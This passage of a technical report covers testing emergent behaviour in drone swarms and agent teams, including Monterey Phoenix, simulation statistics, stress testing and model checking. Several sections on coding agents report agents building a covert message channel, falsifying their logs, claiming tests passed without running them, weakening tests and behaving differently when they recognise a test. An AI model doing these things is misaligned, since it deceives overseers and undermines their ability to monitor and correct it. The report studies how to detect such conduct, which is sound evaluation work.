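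A swarm that never leaves the ground meets every negative requirement, so positive requirements are needed too, and Fasano and Silva would develop the two together. Testers also can't prove through trials alone that a swarm will never violate a requirement. If they see no violations in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Even 1,000 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of one violation per 350 runs.

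### Listing the possible sequences with Monterey Phoenix

Requirements go wrong partly because people imagine only a few of the ways a mission can unfold. Monterey Phoenix, a modelling language and tool that Mikhail Auguston developed at the Naval Postgraduate School, generates the ones they miss. The school's *Monterey Phoenix Behavior Modeling* says users will discover requirements they did not know they had when they see sequences of events that violate them.

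*UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes* (Revill, 2016) explains the method. The modeller describes each actor, such as a drone, an operator or the surroundings, as a series of events, and marks which events are optional, alternative or repeated. Separate constraints link the actors, for instance by requiring one actor to send a message before another receives it. The program then produces every sequence the model allows within the scope, which is a limit on the number of repetitions. In Revill's simplest air battle, a scope of one gives each side a single drone, and there are four outcomes: both survive, both are destroyed, only the blue drone survives, or only the red drone survives. People read the sequences, or write a check that marks any sequence that breaks a stated condition.

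*Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018) applied the method to a battle between a blue and a red drone swarm. At a scope of two, the program produced 162 sequences, and 152 of them contained the same unwanted behaviour, in which the blue swarm went home before it had destroyed all the red drones. This happened because the model treated any hit as the signal to leave. Giles changed the model so that the blue swarm could leave only when the number of hits equalled the number of red drones.

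Other sequences needed more judgement. In two of eight sequences from another version of the battle, the swarm kept tracking a target after low power should have sent it home. Giles notes that a commander defending a valuable ship might want this, and might treat the drones as expendable. Revill came across a similar question in a search-and-rescue model, where a drone low on fuel followed its fail-safe rule and flew home just after finding a possible survivor. Revill concluded that the operator should be able to keep the drone on the scene, even if that meant losing it, or send another to replace it.

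The method depends on most errors showing up in small examples, which Revill, following the computer scientist Daniel Jackson, calls the small scope hypothesis. Some evidence supports it. Revill cites an earlier test by Kristin Giammarco in which a model showed nothing at a scope of 20 that had not already appeared at a scope of three. Giammarco (2017) also reports that students, some still in high school, have used Monterey Phoenix to expose behaviours nobody had specified. The earlier example of two lines of drones meeting in a narrow street would also support the hypothesis, because two drones that both follow the stopping rule are enough to cause the jam.

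But some problems appear only in large groups. If a radio channel becomes overloaded at 30 drones, a model with three will not show it. The 10% limit on stationary robots does not work at that size either, because a single stopped robot breaks it in any group of ten or fewer. Raising the scope soon takes a lot of computation. For a mission to intercept smugglers at sea, Giles got 11 sequences at a scope of two when the model included only broad tactics. Adding individual manoeuvres raised the number to 3,072, and the run took an hour and three quarters.

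A larger scope would not add anything the modeller had left out. At a military exercise in 2010, a hawk attacked and disabled a small drone. Revill points out that Monterey Phoenix could have shown this only if somebody had included wildlife in the model, although a general "environment" actor might have prompted someone to think of it. Giles left out equipment failures and treated each group of drones as one unit that carries out one tactic at a time. Her model can therefore expose faults in the mission plan, but not emergent behaviour that arises from drones reacting to their neighbours.

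### Three requirements for a team of coding agents

Suppose a company has twelve language-model agents maintaining its payroll software. Some write changes, others test or review them, and one merges approved changes into the main version. The company could set the group these requirements:

- At no time during a job, even when idle, may agents exchange information except through the task board and the code repository.
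- In any seven days, every merged change must have passed the full set of tests in exactly the form in which it was merged, unless a named person approved an emergency exception.
- In any seven days, fewer than 1% of merged changes may make the tests easier to pass without improving the software.

A program can check the testing requirement without human help. Each version of the code has a unique identifier, so the program only has to compare the version that passed with the version that was merged. The requirement has to cover the group because the group can break it even when each agent does its job. For example, a tester passes a change, its author then corrects a small mistake, and a third agent merges the corrected version, treating it as tested. Quartuccio (2018) gives similar examples of sequences to look for in Monterey Phoenix, such as an authorisation that comes before any request.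 The merge example needs only three agents and one change, so a small model should be enough to find it.

Work on automatic checks of this kind already exists. *TraceDance* (2026) describes 28 types of agent behaviour drawn from real sessions with two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. One type is claiming that tests passed without having run them. The researchers kept only behaviours they could locate from recorded events, so the 28 types do not show what share of bad behaviour a program could catch. Agents must also be unable to alter the records, since some agents in the July 2026 incident falsified theirs.

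A program can only partly check the communication requirement. It can log network connections and flag anything that one agent writes and another reads outside the two approved places, but it would have to cover every shared service, including those the agents have good reason to use, such as the package service where the July agents left their messages. The requirement also covers only the route a message takes. If one agent uses the task board to persuade another to skip a review, it still meets the requirement, and someone has to read the message to see the problem.

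Judging whether a change has weakened the tests is mostly a task for people. A program can flag deleted tests and loosened pass marks, but an agent that removes a feature is right to delete that feature's tests. Reviewers would have to read the flagged changes and a random sample of the rest. To be 95% confident that the true rate of violations was below 1%, they would need to find none in a random sample of about 300 changes. A small team may not merge that many in a week, so the company might have to accept a longer window or a looser limit. It should also have two people judge some of the same changes, because frequent disagreement would make the measured rate unreliable.

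### Specifying what nobody foresaw

*How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior?* (2022) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that developers did not specify but that people observe when the system runs. On that definition, nobody can write a requirement for a particular emergent behaviour in advance, because specifying it would make it no longer emergent.

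Testers can reply that they can forbid a result without predicting the behaviour that causes it. A drone that leaves its permitted area has broken a rule, whether the cause was wind, a software fault or a chain of reactions among its neighbours. Similarly, testers can forbid the coding team's agents from communicating outside approved channels without foreseeing that they will build a message board inside a package service. If testers had applied that ban to the July agents and monitored it properly, they would have caught the first request for help.

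I think the reply is right about bans on observable results, but its argument weakens as the ban gets broader. "Cause no harm" covers almost any surprise but gives a tester nothing to measure. A precise ban is easier to check but also easier to get around, as with the robot arm's list of objects. Broad bans can also rule out behaviour that people want. Giles found that when she constrained the interactions in her model too tightly, some desired sequences disappeared.

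Engineers can also deal with surprises by setting an operating envelope, which limits the conditions in which a system may be used. If they have tested a swarm only in light wind, they can forbid flights in strong wind without predicting what would happen there. But Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, caution that a system may have difficulty detecting that it is near the edge of its envelope, and that validating an envelope is still an open research question. Wind speed can at least be measured. For coding agents, the relevant conditions might include how many of their tasks are impossible, which the people setting the tasks may not know. Impossible tasks contributed to the July incident.

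A requirement must also include a response for when the group breaks it. If OpenAI had had a written ban and a fixed response, such as pausing every run until someone had read the messages, its on-call staff would not have had to decide in June whether the agents' message board was a reason to stop the evaluation.

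## Simulation campaigns and the search for failures

A written limit helps testers only if they can find the situations in which the group breaks it. They usually start in simulation. How much a campaign reveals depends on how well the simulator models the agents and their surroundings, and on which runs the testers choose.

### How an agent-based simulation works

In an agent-based simulation, the programmer writes rules for each member and none for the group. A run with a drone swarm usually goes like this:

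1. The program places the drones and sets the conditions, such as wind and obstacles, drawing some of them at random.
2. It works out what each drone can sense from its position, including nearby drones and any messages within radio range.
3. It applies each drone's rules to that information to get the drone's next action.
4. It moves all the drones forward by one time step and settles chance events, such as whether a message gets through.
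5. It records every position and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the mission ends or time runs out.
6. It computes the collective properties from the record, for instance the largest share of drones that were stationary at any moment.

In *UAV Swarm Tactics*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Gaertner (2013) applied this method to a simulated battle between two swarms of 50 drones. Each drone had a few rules for moving, fighting and working with its teammates. Gaertner varied twelve factors, including the swarms' starting positions and the number of drones that could go after each enemy. The weight each swarm gave to attack over defence mattered most. The results also suggested that a smaller swarm that concentrated on attack could destroy the enemy's most valuable target while taking heavy losses, an outcome that wasn't written into any drone's rules.

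### What a clean record proves

The simplest way to choose runs is at random. Testers estimate how often each condition will occur in service, for instance from weather records, and the program draws the conditions for each run at those frequencies. The share of runs that fail is an estimate of the failure rate in service, provided the simulator and the testers' estimates are accurate.

Often no run fails. Suppose the true probability of failure in one run is p, and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. Testers find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

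(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than this value of p, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large n, it is close to the 3/n given earlier because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent runs, none failing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
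| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

Testers would need about three million runs without a failure to show that a swarm fails less than once in a million missions. Comparing two safe systems also takes very large samples. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for two systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In a set of 75 million simulated encounters, the chance of a near mid-air collision was 0.044% with the older system, TCAS, and 0.036% with its replacement, ACAS X. With separate random samples for each system, testers would need about 1.2 million encounters per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

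### When runs influence one another

The calculation multiplies the chances of success together, which is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose 1,000 clean runs came in ten batches of 100, and the runs in each batch shared something that made them all succeed or all fail. The testers would have only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 26%. The bound would be 45% with five batches and 95% with one.

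Usually the link is weaker. Statisticians use a rough correction for the number of independent runs that a sample is worth:

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in a batch and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same batch. With batches of 100, a correlation of 0.01 reduces 1,000 runs to about 500 effective runs and doubles the bound to 0.6%. A correlation of 0.1 leaves about 92 effective runs and a bound of 3.2%.

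Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because there is no variation to measure if every run succeeded. They have to make the runs independent by resetting everything between runs and closing any channel from one run to another. This is easy for a simulated drone swarm, although a programmer who starts every run from the same random seed will get 1,000 copies of one run. It was much harder in the July 2026 incident, where the agents built the channel themselves.

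### Designed experiments

Random sampling spends many runs on ordinary conditions. In a designed experiment, testers choose the factors that might matter, give each one a few values, called levels, and pick combinations that let them separate the factors' effects. A full factorial design runs every combination. An orthogonal array runs a balanced selection, as in this example with three factors at two levels each:

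| Run | Wind | Visibility | Search speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | good | slow |
| 2 | low | poor | fast |
| 3 | high | good | fast |
| 4 | high | poor | slow |

Any two factors appear in all four of their combinations. Testers can therefore estimate the effect of wind by comparing the two high-wind runs with the two low-wind runs, because each pair includes both levels of visibility and both speeds. For larger arrays, they can estimate effects by regression. But the four-run design never combines high wind, poor visibility and a fast search, so it will miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present. A full factorial of eight runs would find it.

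Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, tried this approach on a simulator belonging to the Norwegian company Kongsberg. It simulated one autonomous boat looking for a vessel in distress, so the results concern a single machine and its surroundings, not a swarm. A run failed if the boat did not detect the vessel. The first array tested twelve factors in 16 runs, and six of the factors had an effect. The second varied six conditions, such as wind, waves and the vessel's position, across five levels each. The boat failed in one of 25 runs with a low-resolution camera and seven of 25 with a high-resolution one.

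The team then ran smaller arrays around the conditions that worried its experts. It used 259 runs in total, while full factorials would have taken 52,315. To check what one of the eight-run arrays had missed, the researchers ran all 64 combinations. The array had found six failing combinations, while the full set contained 40. The full set also showed that failures depended on several factors acting together, although the team had chosen its arrays expecting such effects to be insignificant. Engineers could tell from the array that the boat performed badly in those conditions, but could not use it to list the combinations to avoid.

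The low-resolution camera produced a stranger result. Around one failing combination, every run failed when the team shifted the factors by 0.08% of their range, and none failed at 0.16%. Haugen and colleagues put the probability of failure in the surrounding region at roughly 1%, which is the failing pocket's share of the region along one factor. If the pocket is equally narrow in all six factors, it fills less than one ten-billionth of the region, and eight planned runs would be extremely unlikely to hit it. More likely, the simulator contains a great many such pockets, this one is longer in some directions than the runs showed, or the software has a fault at that point. The team recommended no changes for this camera, but I think it should first have found out which explanation was right.

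The US Army has applied designed experiments to whole swarms. In *Simulation Experimentation of Swarms* (2024), Jablonski, Mezzacappa and colleagues simulated 10 to 50 drones searching the Japanese city of Kobe for 919 earthquake survivors. They varied the size of the swarm, its radio range and the mix of three roles. One role kept the radio network connected, and the other two searched in tight or loose formation. The team spread 1,000 combinations evenly over the possible settings and ran each one ten times. They then trained a neural network on 750 combinations to predict how long a search would take, tuned it on 150 and checked it on the remaining 100.

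Larger swarms finished sooner, up to the maximum of 50, but extending the radio range beyond about 350 metres helped little. The best mix of roles changed during the mission. Loose formations found the first survivors fastest but were usually less useful after that. The network lets planners estimate results for settings that nobody simulated, but it adds its own errors, and in one of the 100 check cases it badly underestimated the time needed towards the end of the mission.

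### Testing members and groups

A tester with a fixed budget also has to divide it between testing single agents and testing the whole group. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) recommends many cheap tests on components and fewer, more realistic tests as the components are assembled. Its example is a network of satellites that watches for illegal shipping. Testers first check the control software exhaustively or nearly so, using simulated inputs. They then test a complete satellite on the ground with simulated sensor readings, and finally test the satellites in orbit together with their human controllers.

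For the middle stages they suggest covering arrays, which are sets of runs that include every combination of a chosen number of settings at least once. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings. Such an array will trigger any failure that depends on just two settings, provided the failure always occurs when both are present. The results may not show which two settings caused the failure, and the array can miss failures that need three.

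Some tests are also redundant when agents are identical. Swapping the positions of two identical satellites produces a test that looks new but repeats the old one. Ten identical drones can be assigned to ten positions in more than 3.6 million ways, all of which amount to the same test. Lanus and colleagues propose a tool that would leave out these duplicates, but they had not built it. Their satellite example is hypothetical, and they leave open whether component tests can predict mission success. That question matters most for swarms, as the drones stuck in the narrow street show.

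### Searches that steer towards failure

Testers usually fix the runs of a designed experiment before they start, while an adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next run. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the result. For example, an obstacle might move slightly and close the only channel to a submarine's destination.

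*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes how RAPT works. RAPT fits a statistical model to the runs completed so far, which predicts the score for every untested condition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then simulates a condition where the predicted score changes steeply and few runs are nearby, and updates the model. Finally, it gives testers pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes, from which they can choose live tests.

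The team first tested RAPT on mathematical functions whose boundaries were known. RAPT covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs needed by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads runs evenly over the range of each factor. But going from two factors to three greatly increased the number of runs, and a swarm has many more than three factors. The team also used RAPT on a simulated submarine with six factors, but could not check the result because the true boundary was unknown.

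Randomness in the system weakens the search. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added noise to test functions modelled on a submarine, which blurred the boundary between success and failure. As the blur widened, more of RAPT's runs missed the boundary. When the blur's standard deviation reached 0.35, in tests that ranged from 0 to 0.4, RAPT spread its runs no differently from an ordinary evenly spaced design. Using continuous measurements instead of pass or fail helped when the submarine's navigation drifted. The pass-or-fail boundaries became useless, but boundaries based on the submarine's distance from the waypoint and the recovery point stayed as sharp as before.

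According to the thesis *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, naval testing facilities use RAPT to identify the environments that trigger faults in underwater vehicles. The Department of Defense guidebook also lists RAPT, with the warning that searches of this kind need sufficiently representative simulations.

Adaptive stress testing has a different aim, which is to find the most likely way for a system to fail. Almost any aircraft will collide with another if both pilots behave strangely enough, so a list of possible collisions is of little use. Researchers from NASA, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and elsewhere treated the search as a game. In each simulated encounter, an algorithm chooses the pilots' manoeuvres and receives a score:

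score = bonus for a near collision − closest distance if there was none + sum of log(probability of each step)

The distance term guides the algorithm towards near collisions before it has found any. The last term lowers the score for manoeuvres that real pilots seldom make. For two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues based the probabilities of these manoeuvres on a model of American air traffic built from radar data.

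Researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X and found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These are not accident rates, because the researchers started with aircraft already on course to come close and then searched for failures. In the other encounters, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search algorithm had missed it.

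One of the three-aircraft failures is an example of harmful emergent behaviour. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level and lets them go around it. The search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages, so they all held the same vertical rate and kept converging. No test with two aircraft could have shown this. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem, but the search found it independently.

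The same team also searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. It ran both on 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best results from each situation. Of these 27,000 results, 28 were near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided. In the reverse search, 39 were near collisions with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. A developer could use this method to look for anything a software update has made worse.

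*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to self-driving cars and found that a neural network could search more efficiently than the original algorithm and identify failures that were more likely to occur.

### Breeding harder tests for a flock

*Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Wei, Timmis and Alexander, 2017) provides the clearest comparison of adaptive and random testing on a swarm. Ten simulated robots had to cross a 6 m by 6 m arena as a flock, and each test was an arrangement of obstacles. A genetic algorithm started with 20 random arrangements. In each of 20 generations, it combined and altered the two that disrupted the flock most and replaced the two that disrupted it least.

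The score had two parts. The first was how well the robots' headings agreed, from 0 for complete disorder to 1 for perfect alignment. The second was social entropy, which is zero when the robots form one cluster and rises as they break up. To measure variety, the team sorted failures into 20 types by the speed and direction of the robots that split off. With 8,000 simulated runs for each method, the evolved tests found 17 types, including all nine that random tests found.

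The comparison slightly favours the genetic algorithm, because the 8,000 runs exclude the many that the team spent tuning its settings. The team also tuned them only for this arena and this number of robots. Even so, random testing found far fewer failures than existed, and a tester who saw only its results might have thought the list was nearly complete.

### What simulation campaigns miss

A search finds the kinds of failure that its score rewards. Wei and colleagues wanted to study splits in the flock, so they assumed that collisions did no damage and left them out of the score. If an arrangement of obstacles kept the flock together but made its robots hit each other repeatedly, the algorithm would give it a poor score and discard it. Someone using the same tool to judge safety would need a different score.

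In the Army's Kobe experiment, the score was the time the drones took to find 90% of the survivors. The researchers could not see from this score that all the drones went back to recharge at the same moment, leaving none searching. They noticed this when they plotted the drones' positions minute by minute. An engineer could have found the cause in the code without necessarily seeing its effect on the swarm. Jablonski and colleagues suggest staggering the launches or using several launch sites.

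People cannot watch every run in a campaign of 10,000. *Challenges in Detecting Emergent Behavior in System Testing* (Kjeldaas, Haugen and Syverud, 2021) studied a defense and aerospace company and found that relying on engineers to analyse test data by hand made emergent behaviour harder to detect. Software can flag runs with unusual data for people to watch. This would not necessarily have helped in the Kobe case, though, because it was normal for the drones to recharge together.

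Simulators also leave things out. The aircraft simulator did not include the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced are rarer in reality than its probabilities imply. Omissions can also hide failures. A model without wildlife, for example, could never produce the hawk attack. More simulation runs will not reveal such failures, so testers also need to use real machines.

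### Running the search on language-model agents

Testers of language-model agents often don't need a simulator. Coding agents work in software, so a company can copy its code repository, task board and tools, and run the real agents in the copy. This removes much of the modelling error found in drone tests. Testers still have to imitate the people who make requests and any outside services they can't copy.

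Some developers of automated attacks now measure what agents do with their tools, which is a better basis for a search than what they write. *T-MAP* (2026) uses the record of an agent's tool calls to evolve its test prompts, and counts a failure only when the agent carries out the harmful action. Testing a model outside its normal job can give misleading results. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, notes that models can recognise some unreliable websites when asked only to detect them, but still rely on those sites when working as search agents. It also describes efficiently fitting a large number of test cases to one particular agent as an open problem.

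Cost is the most obvious obstacle. If one job by the twelve coding agents described earlier costs $20, a campaign of 10,000 runs, like the Army's, would cost $200,000. Haugen's first array of 16 runs would cost $320. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) also treat the cost of finding failures as the practical limit on automated testing of language models. They use a team of agents as the tester and revise each agent's role and the information it receives from case to case. They point out that the target's response shows whether a test worked but not which of the team's decisions to change. A company whose own group of agents had failed would have the same difficulty and could address it in the same way, by recording what information each agent received.

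Random variation adds to the number of runs needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new setting raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%, testers need about 200 jobs with each setting. An adaptive search makes many such comparisons, and RAPT's results suggest that with too few repeats it may do no better than an evenly spread design. Continuous scores should help here too, because the share of changes that agents merged without testing gives a search more information than whether they merged any untested changes at all.

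Adaptive stress testing is harder to transfer because it requires an estimate of how likely each disturbance is. Radar data show how pilots fly, but few companies have an equally good record of the requests, errors and interruptions their agents will meet. Without one, the search will tend to produce failures that might never occur in service. The search also has to return to an earlier point in a run and try something else. Lee and colleagues did this by replaying the simulator's random numbers, which outside testers usually can't do with a commercial model. They can instead save the agents' messages and files and restart from there, although the agents may behave differently each time.

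Scoring is harder than it was with drones. A program can measure the distance between two aircraft exactly, but a person or another language model has to judge whether an agent weakened a test without good reason. Suppose agents do this in five of 1,000 jobs, and an automatic judge catches all five but also flags 2% of the acceptable jobs. About 20 of its 25 alarms will be false. An adaptive search could make this worse by steering towards jobs that confuse the judge, since those get the same score as real failures. People therefore need to check the results during the search, before it uses up its remaining runs on the judge's mistakes.

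Agents may also recognise that they are in a test, as the July agents did. If they behave better when they think they are being tested, the 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean runs applies only to failures in tests, not to failures on real jobs. A search could make this worse, because its scenarios look less like ordinary jobs as they become more extreme. Building tests from real past jobs should make them harder to recognise, but testers can't assume this has worked just because no agent mentions a test.

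For the coding team, I would start with an array of eight settings, which is enough to compare seven factors at two levels each, such as the number of agents, the time allowed and the share of impossible tasks. Twenty jobs in each setting would cost $3,200. An adaptive search could then concentrate on the worst setting, with people checking the failures. Neither stage would give the failure rate in ordinary use, because both deliberately choose unusual conditions. To estimate that rate, the company would need a new random sample of normal jobs, each run in a separate copy of the software with no connection to the others. If 300 such jobs produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%.

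That bound would apply only to the model the company had tested, so it would have to draw a new sample when the supplier replaced the model. The company could also use the aircraft researchers' comparison, giving the old and new models the same jobs and searching for those on which only the new one fails.

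## Formal verification of swarms

Simulation covers only the runs that testers try, so it can estimate how often a swarm fails but cannot rule out a failure. Formal verification aims to do so. Engineers write a mathematical model of the swarm and prove that a requirement holds in every run the model allows. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that autonomous robots need formal verification because testing and simulation alone cannot ensure correct behaviour. Swarm researchers have mostly used model checking, which automatically searches all of a model's states for violations of a stated property.

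### How a model checker works

A state is everything recorded in the model about the system at one moment, and a transition is an allowed step from one state to another. For example, the narrow street described earlier can be simplified to a single lane of four squares. Drone A starts in square 1 and heads for square 4, while drone B starts in square 4 and heads for square 1. At each step, one drone moves forward a square if the square ahead is empty.

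Each state gives A's square and then B's. The model starts in (1, 4) and can go to (2, 4) or (1, 3), and then to (3, 4), (2, 3) or (1, 2). In each of the last three states, the drones are face to face and neither can move. The drones can reach no other states, so the checker has only six to examine.

Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always p" means that p is true in every state of every run. "Eventually p" means that every run reaches a state in which p is true. Here is one property of each kind:

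- Always (A and B are in different squares). In plain words, the drones never collide.
- Eventually (A is in square 4). In plain words, A gets to the end of the street sooner or later, whatever happens on the way.

The collision property holds because the drones do not share a square in any of the six states. The property about reaching square 4 fails, and the checker returns a counterexample, a run that violates the property: (1, 4), (2, 4), (3, 4), and then no further movement. Testing only for collisions would not have revealed this failure.

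One "always" property for real robots is that none ever enters the zone in front of a fire exit. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked this property for the cloakroom swarm. Engineers can also combine the operators. For example, "always eventually connected" means a robot may lose touch with its neighbours but will always regain it later.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends model checking particularly for safety-critical behaviour. It also covers theorem proving, in which an engineer builds a proof with interactive software, and static analysis, which checks program code for faults without running it.

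### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Suppose each robot in a swarm can be in one of six states, such as searching, carrying or avoiding a collision. Five robots have 6^5, or 7,776, joint states. Fifty robots have 6^50, or about 8 × 10^38, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need more than 10^22 years to examine them all. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion".

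Counter abstraction is one way round it. The model records how many robots are in each state and ignores which robots they are. With n robots and six states, the number of possible counts is:

(n + 5)! ÷ (n! × 5!)

| Robots | Joint states | States after counter abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 252 |
| 50 | about 8 × 10^38 | 3,478,761 |
| 500 | about 10^389 | about 2.7 × 10^11 |

A checker can handle three million states easily. The figure for 500 robots is still large, but far smaller than the full count.

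The saving depends on the robots being identical and therefore interchangeable. Counting them also loses information. A count can show whether more than 10% of the robots are stationary, provided that "stationary" is one of the six states, but not whether a given robot has moved in the last 100 seconds, which was another of the cloakroom requirements. If five robots are stationary throughout an hour, the counts are the same whether they are always the same five or different robots taking turns. The model also omits positions, so it cannot distinguish four robots waiting in a corner from four blocking a doorway.

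### From NASA's asteroid swarm to the alpha algorithm

NASA looked into formal methods early, for a proposed mission that would send small swarms of spacecraft to study the asteroid belt. Rouff and colleagues compared several methods for the mission in 2004 and later selected four. Communicating Sequential Processes describes programs that exchange messages, and the Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems adds priorities and probabilities. X-machines are state machines with a memory, and Unity Logic is used to prove statements about how a program's state changes.

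*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team behind the 2004 comparison concluded that no single method had all the properties needed to assure the swarm's behaviour. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues) notes that the team called for new techniques and did not carry out full verification experiments.

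British researchers chose a much smaller problem, the alpha algorithm, which keeps a group of robots together using only short-range radio. Each robot normally drives straight ahead and regularly checks which other robots are in range. If the number of neighbours drops below a threshold, called alpha, the robot turns round to avoid leaving the swarm. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction, which prevents the swarm from clumping together. *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, by Winfield, Sa and colleagues, had already specified the behaviour of such a swarm in temporal logic. In 2012 Dixon and colleagues ran a model checker on the algorithm.

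Dixon and colleagues modelled up to three robots on a square grid that wrapped round, so a robot leaving at the top reappeared at the bottom. Each robot had a position, one of four directions and one of two modes, driving normally or trying to get back. On a 5 × 5 grid this gives 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states per robot, or 8 million joint states for three. On an 8 × 8 grid, three robots have more than 134 million. Simulations of the algorithm typically used 40 robots, which would have about 10^108 joint states on the larger grid.

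They checked whether every robot is always eventually connected, with alpha set to one neighbour. The answer depended on what they assumed about timing:

| Order in which robots move | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, as long as every robot keeps getting turns | Fails | Fails |
| One at a time, each moving once per round in any order | Fails | Fails |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
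| All at once | Holds | Fails |

Dixon and colleagues decided that simultaneous movement best matched the real robots, which drive at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times during each step. Two robots that lose contact therefore react at almost the same moment. The researchers had expected the loosest timing assumption to be the most realistic, because real robots share no clock. But it allowed one robot to take hundreds of steps while another stood still, and the counterexamples relied on delays that real robots would not have.

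In the three-robot counterexample with simultaneous movement, robots 1 and 2 drive north within range of each other. Robot 3 starts next to them but drives south, loses contact after one step, turns round and follows. All three now drive north at the same speed, so robot 3 stays two squares behind forever. Robots 1 and 2 each still have one neighbour, so neither turns back.

Neither doubling the radio range nor raising alpha to two helped. The team also proved that such a counterexample on one grid can be extended to any larger grid, so it did not need to check larger grids for the same fault.

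The property would be too weak for a larger swarm. Four robots could split into two pairs that drive apart forever, and the checker would report no violation because every robot would still have a neighbour.

### Larger grids and a dispute about timing

In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours of Swarm Navigation Algorithms*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) found a way to model-check swarms on larger grids. Shifting every robot two squares east or rotating the whole formation doesn't change the swarm's behaviour, but an ordinary model treats each version as a separate state. The researchers fixed one robot at the origin, facing north, and recorded the others relative to it. When that robot would move north, the model instead moves all the others south.

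For three robots on a 6 × 6 grid, this method cut one check from almost ten hours to seven minutes. The largest grid the computer could check grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16. The method saves much less as the number of robots grows, because it removes only one robot's position and direction.

Dixon and colleagues chose to model the robots as moving simultaneously. Antuña and colleagues left out simultaneous movement because it would allow two robots in adjacent squares to swap places in a single step, and real robots would collide. Both teams had good physical reasons for their choice, and both found that the three-robot swarm can lose a member. The two-robot result is less secure because it holds only under simultaneous movement.

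They also wrote a second model of the alpha algorithm, with its own collision-avoidance mechanism, and got different verification results for the same swarm configurations. Someone with only one model of a swarm would not know whether another reasonable model would produce a different result.

### Probabilities for a foraging swarm

An ordinary model checker determines whether a bad run is possible, but a military tester usually also wants to know how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each transition and computes the probability that a property holds.

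In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to analyse robots that gather food for a nest. At any moment, each robot is searching, grabbing, depositing, heading home or resting. Searching uses energy and food supplies it, so they examined whether the swarm gains or loses energy overall. Modelling each robot separately would have limited them to a few robots. They instead used counter abstraction, which tracks only how many robots are in each state, and analysed swarms of 100 to 500.

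In one scenario food gradually became scarce, and verification showed that the swarm's energy never fell more than 5% below its starting level before the mission ended. In another, robots left the nest more readily when their teammates were finding food, and the probability that at least ten robots were searching at a given time after the first 2,000 seconds was 0.99.

To keep the model small, Konur and colleagues replaced each robot's random choices with equations for the average number of robots moving between states, rounded to whole robots. These averages leave out unlucky runs in which unusually many robots fail at once. In one query, PRISM returned a probability of 0.59 that the swarm would stay at or above its starting energy after 2,000 seconds, but the query covered many swarm sizes and many probabilities of finding food. The 0.59 therefore seems to be mainly the share of those settings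 in which the swarm keeps at least its starting energy, and a commander should not read it as the chance that a particular swarm will do so.

The model also left out collision avoidance, although robots that crowd around the same food get in each other's way. The researchers planned to add it later.

Another option is statistical model checking, which samples runs of the model to estimate the probability that a property holds. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, 2016) uses it together with exhaustive checking on a swarm of flying vehicles that search for a target the way ants forage. Sampling can handle more vehicles, but it gives an estimate with the same kind of error bounds as a simulation campaign.

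### Proofs for any number of robots

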